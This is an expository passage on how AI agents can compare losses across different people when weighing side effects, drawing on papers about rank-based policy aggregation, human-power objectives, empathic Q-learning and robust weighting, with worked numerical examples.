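### Hammond and the judgment of whoever decides

*Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Hammond, 2012) opens with Robbins's remark about value judgments, but treats comparisons between people as something we do make and should make. On this view, saying that Eva's loss is greater than Frank's expresses an ethical judgment about whom to protect. The designer can't avoid that judgment by using a formula, because choosing the formula requires making it.

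Hammond's view can be circular. If "Eva loses more" just means that the robot ought to protect Eva, it can't also be the reason for protecting her. The view fits better when the judgment is general, such as that death is equally bad for everyone, and the agent then applies it to cases its designer never considered.

Ethical judgments also differ. One designer may think each of Ben's points is worth 10 of Ana's, and another may say 5, which is enough to change the sum rule's choice from Q to R. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, asks how to combine comparisons made by different observers. Under mild conditions, if the observers can compare only levels and differences, the only way to combine their views is to let one observer dictate. If their comparisons also have a meaningful zero, so that ratios make sense, their figures can be combined by raising each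 to a fixed power and multiplying the results. A team of designers who disagree about how to compare Ana and Ben can therefore run into Arrow's problem again while trying to escape it.

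## Ways to compare losses without statistical normalization

Instead of dividing each person's loss by a normalizer, a designer can replace the values with something that seems easier to compare, such as each person's ranking of the options, their chances of reaching various goals, or what the agent itself would lose in their place. The designer can also state openly how much each person's losses count. All of these methods still compare people, though some make the comparison easier to see.

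### Ranks among all possible policies

Changing Ana's unit doesn't change which of two plans she prefers, so a method that uses only rankings gives the same result whatever unit she uses. One such method is the Borda count. With ten options, each voter gives 9 points to their favourite, 8 to the next and so on down to 0, and the option with the most points wins.

An agent can't rank its policies one by one, because it has infinitely many if it may choose actions at random. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari and colleagues measure volumes instead of counting. Each policy is a point in the polytope described earlier, and person i gives policy π the score

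Fᵢ(π) = (volume of the policies that i likes no better than π) / (volume of all policies)

A score of 0.8 means the person likes π at least as much as 80 percent of all policies. The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total score. The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest score is as high as possible.

That lowest score can always reach 1/e, or about 0.37, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its point of balance. Any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, and the policies that a person likes less than the centroid fill one side of such a cut. The centroid doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so better policies often exist. The agent finds one by trying different scores q and checking whether some policy gives everybody at least q.

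Even with a guaranteed position among all policies, someone whose score would be 0.99 if the agent did nothing could fall to 0.37. A side-effect penalty could instead count how far each person's score falls from that baseline. The figures below are calculated for the three bystanders, not taken from the paper. They assume that a policy is a list of ten probabilities, one for each outcome in the reference set.

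| | Score at baseline | Fall under P | Fall under Q | Fall under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.866 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.099 |
| Chloe | 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.490 | 0.990 | 0.965 |

Plan R gives Ana a 20 percent chance of her bad outcome. Only 0.8⁹, or 13.4 percent, of policies make that outcome more likely than R does, so her score falls to 0.134. Both the sum rule and the maximin rule favour R.

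Chloe gets almost no protection. Four of the ten outcomes are worth 40 to her, so nearly every mixture of outcomes gives her more than her baseline of 4. Because that baseline is already near the bottom of her ranking, her rank can barely drop, even though plan P takes three quarters of what she has.

The result also depends on whether the designer ranks mixtures of the outcomes. If the designer ranks only the ten outcomes, even a 1 percent chance of Ana's bad outcome puts her below nine of them and counts as a fall of 0.9. The sum rule then switches to Q. Ranking removes the units, but two people's losses count as equal when both people fall past the same share of policies, and that share depends on what the designer includes in the ranking.

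### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated inspector who looks after five warehouses and can visit at most one per step. A visit returns a warehouse to normal. An unvisited warehouse is likely to become risky and then have an incident. Everyone loses 1 point for each visit, and each person who cares about a warehouse loses 100 to 250 points when it has an incident.

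The researchers then multiplied each person's incident penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of people. With five people, one person's penalty for the same incident could be 20 times another's. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, and averaged it over 10 random versions of the problem.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 people with one warehouse each | Gini index, 10 people with random warehouses |
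|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.202 |
| Egalitarian (highest minimum reward) | 0.286 | 0.213 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.063 |

The sum rule did badly because it almost ignored one person. But the researchers judged the sum and egalitarian rules by a Gini index calculated from range-normalized rewards, even though both rules used raw rewards. The paper reports no test of the obvious competitor, a sum of range-normalized rewards. The experiment is good evidence that ignoring units can lead to bad outcomes, but it doesn't show whether ranks work better than range normalization.

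Tie-breaking can also reintroduce a dependence on units. When several policies reach the same lowest score, the paper suggests taking the one with the largest sum of rewards, which depends on how the designer has scaled them.

### A shared yardstick

Two people's values have a common unit if some change in the world raises both by the same amount. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, build a theory on this idea. Let φₜ(x) be situation x with t extra units of some good. People's utilities share that unit when

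uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every situation x and every feasible amount t. Money would qualify if an extra dollar always added the same amount to everyone's utility, however rich they were. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions, must add up people's utilities.

Several units can fit the same preferences, though, and the choice of unit can change the decision. For preferences over gambles, relative utilitarianism sums utilities in one of these units, and Harsanyi's weighted sum uses another. Choosing between them requires a further economic or ethical judgment. The theory also doesn't imply that equal numbers mean equal happiness.

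An agent might use the chance of reaching a goal as its yardstick, since it can estimate that chance without learning anyone's utilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, define the value of a goal as

V(s) = expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps needed to reach the goal from state s. The value is 1 at the goal and 0 if the goal is out of reach. With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away is worth 0.729. If a robot leaves a crate in the way and the trip now takes five steps, the value drops to 0.590, a loss of 0.139.

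In the paper, these are the agent's own future goals, and every state of the world counts equally as a possible goal. In one test world, the agent had to push a box aside to finish its task. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state pushed the box into a corner, because any push made returning impossible and the corner was on the shortest route. An agent rewarded for future goals pushed the box to where it could still be moved.

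Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, apply a similar measure to people. Their robot doesn't try to find out what anyone wants. It estimates each person's chance of reaching each of many possible goals and combines the chances into a measure of power:

power = log₂ Σ (chance of reaching the goal)²

The sum covers all the person's possible goals, and squaring gives more weight to reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

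The robot then tries to minimize the sum of 2^(−power) over everyone. Taking a person from 1 bit to 0 raises this sum by ½. Increasing the power of one other person who has 1 bit lowers it by less than ½, however large the increase, so it can't make up for the loss. Gains to two others can, for example if both go from 1 bit to 3.

In the paper's learning experiment, a robot with this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped out of the way in all five training runs. The environment included only one person, so the experiment didn't test comparisons between people.

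### Do all goals matter equally?

Heitzig and Potham list comparability between people as a reason to use probabilities, and note that values between 0 and 1 rule out utility monsters. But using the probability that a person reaches a goal is the same as range-normalizing the values of someone who wants nothing else, because a goal that scores 1 if reached and 0 if not has a range of 1. If Eva's only listed goal were to survive and Frank's only listed goal were a quiet afternoon, her death would again count the same as noise that spoiled his afternoon.

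Using a long list of goals for everyone avoids this, because death removes nearly all of Eva's options while noise removes few of Frank's. It also helps Iris, who has stopped wanting to go out, because a blocked ramp takes away every goal beyond her front door, even if she no longer wants them.

The difficulty with counting reachable goals is that some matter much more than others. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives its measure of power from axioms. One axiom requires that power depend only on how many goals a person can reach and with what chances, not on which goals they are. Suppose someone can reach any of 64 goals for certain and the robot removes one. Her loss is log₂ 64 − log₂ 63, about 0.02 bits, whether she can no longer phone her daughter or can no longer sit in a particular chair.

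The measured loss also depends on how the designer divides up the goals. If Iris's list contains eight rooms and one goal called "outdoors", she loses log₂(9/8), or 0.17 bits, when her ramp is blocked. If the designer splits "outdoors" into eight places, she loses 1 bit from the same blocked ramp.

Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could weight goals by how likely people are to have them. This would make the chair count for less. But how often people want something is a poor measure of how much they need it, as with an emergency exit, which most people hardly ever want to reach.

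### Putting the agent in the other's place

An agent's own value function already has a single unit. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, use it to value other agents' situations as well. Their agent imagines swapping places with another agent and asks how much reward it could then expect for itself. It chooses actions by a weighted average:

β × (value of its own situation) + (1 − β) × (value of its situation after the swap)

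The number β measures the agent's selfishness. At β = 1 the agent counts only its own reward, and at β = 0 it counts only its estimate of the other's reward.

In one of the paper's two test worlds, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 point for every step it survives. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. Selfish robots survived longer, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

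In the other world, a robot and a human collect batteries. The first battery is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. Rewards were most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human. The researchers assumed that batteries were worth the same to both, so the robot's guess about the human was correct by design.

The guess goes wrong when the bystander differs from the robot in a relevant way. Harsanyi's imagined exchange of positions includes taking on the other person's body and tastes, but this swap changes only the location. A robot without lungs expects no harm from standing where Eva stands, so it has no reason to put away the solvent. A robot that can climb steps likewise has no reason to keep Iris's ramp clear. The robot can also value things that the bystander doesn't. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for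 plugging itself into a wall, which would do nothing for a cat.

Even the same kind of accident can be more serious for a person than for a robot. If designers set a small penalty for a robot's falls because a new wheel is cheap, the robot will treat a person's fall as equally minor.

Bussmann and colleagues suggest projecting only certain rewards onto others, such as those for physical harm, and letting others signal when something very bad has happened to them. A signal could alert the robot to Eva's asthma. But to weigh her signal against Frank's, the robot would have to know that they mean the same thing by "very bad". The researchers also propose learning what others actually want, which would bring back the arbitrary units of learned rewards.

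### Weights that people set openly

A designer can also choose the exchange rate between bystanders and publish it. Caring coefficients can set this rate, but their effect depends on the units of the value functions, so comparing events is safer. For example, the designer could judge that Ana's fall from her best outcome to her worst is k times as bad as Ben's. One of Ben's points is then worth 10/k of Ana's points. With k = 1, this is range normalization and the sum rule picks Q, but it picks R once k exceeds 1.5. If the agent had learned Ben's values in a different unit, the exchange rate would adjust and the threshold would still be 1.5.

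The people affected could set the weights, but their answers also need a common scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026) represents each stakeholder's priorities as a vector of weights on different criteria, rescales each vector to length 1, and averages the vectors. The researchers note that averaging requires a common normalization and that each stakeholder's weights could instead be scaled to add up to 1.

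The two conventions can give different results. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two criteria, and another weights them in the ratio 3 to 4. If we scale each stakeholder's weight vector to length 1 before averaging, the first criterion gets twice the weight of the second, but if we scale each stakeholder's weights to add up to 1, it gets 2.5 times the weight.

Pooled ratings have a similar problem. *PEBS* warns that a reward model fitted to them describes an average rater who matches no actual person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, treats it as an open question whether a learned reward should represent the average person, a subgroup, each individual or some robust combination.

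### Checking a range of weights

Designers often don't need to know the exact exchange rate. The sum rule picks R as long as one of Ben's points is worth less than about 6.7 of Ana's, so designers who agree that the rate is between 1 and 5 can choose R even if they disagree about the exact value.

If they can agree only on a range from 5 to 12, the choice depends on the rate. One response is robust optimization, which picks the plan that does best in the worst case over all plausible weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) applies it to weights that language models generated for decisions in healthcare. With bystanders, however, the worst case can depend on whose points serve as the unit:

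| | Highest penalty, in Ana's points | Highest penalty, in Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| Plan Q | 40 | 8 |
| Plan R | 56 | 7 |

When losses are measured in Ana's points, the worst case for R is that each of Ben's points is worth 12 of hers, and the agent picks Q. When they are measured in Ben's points, the worst case for both plans is that each of Ana's points is worth a fifth of his, and the agent picks R. The designers' uncertainty is the same in both columns, so even with the safeguard, the agent's choice depends on the unit.

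Dividing each plan's penalty by the lowest penalty available at the same exchange rate gives the same result whichever unit the agent uses. Q's penalty is at most 1.14 times the lowest, while R's can be 1.4 times, so Q is the safer choice on this test. The ratio is undefined if some plan harms nobody, but the agent can then take that plan.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use ratios of this kind for a different uncertainty, about how to combine people's rewards. They consider a family of welfare functions with a parameter p, which includes the average (p = 1) and the minimum (p = −∞). Their algorithm finds a small portfolio of policies such that, for each p in this range, at least one policy comes close to the best attainable welfare. In one test, the policies decided which participants in an Indian maternal health programme would get calls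 from health workers. Two policies were enough to reach about 98 percent of the best attainable welfare for every p, and no portfolio in any of the tests had more than ten policies.

Kim and colleagues vary p while keeping everyone's rewards fixed, and they assume that all the rewards lie between the same two positive numbers. Varying the units is different, because the whole portfolio could change if one group's rewards were 20 times as large. A product of people's gains, which corresponds to p = 0, ranks plans the same way whatever unit is used for each person, but it requires a reference point from which to measure the gains.

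A portfolio that covers different units would have to contain a best plan for every set of weights on the bystanders. Researchers call such a portfolio a convex coverage set. For the three bystanders, the set consists of Q and R, which both dominate P. Neither Q nor R affects Chloe, so the designer can choose between them by asking the people concerned only whether Ana's fall from best to worst would be more than one and a half times as bad as Ben's.
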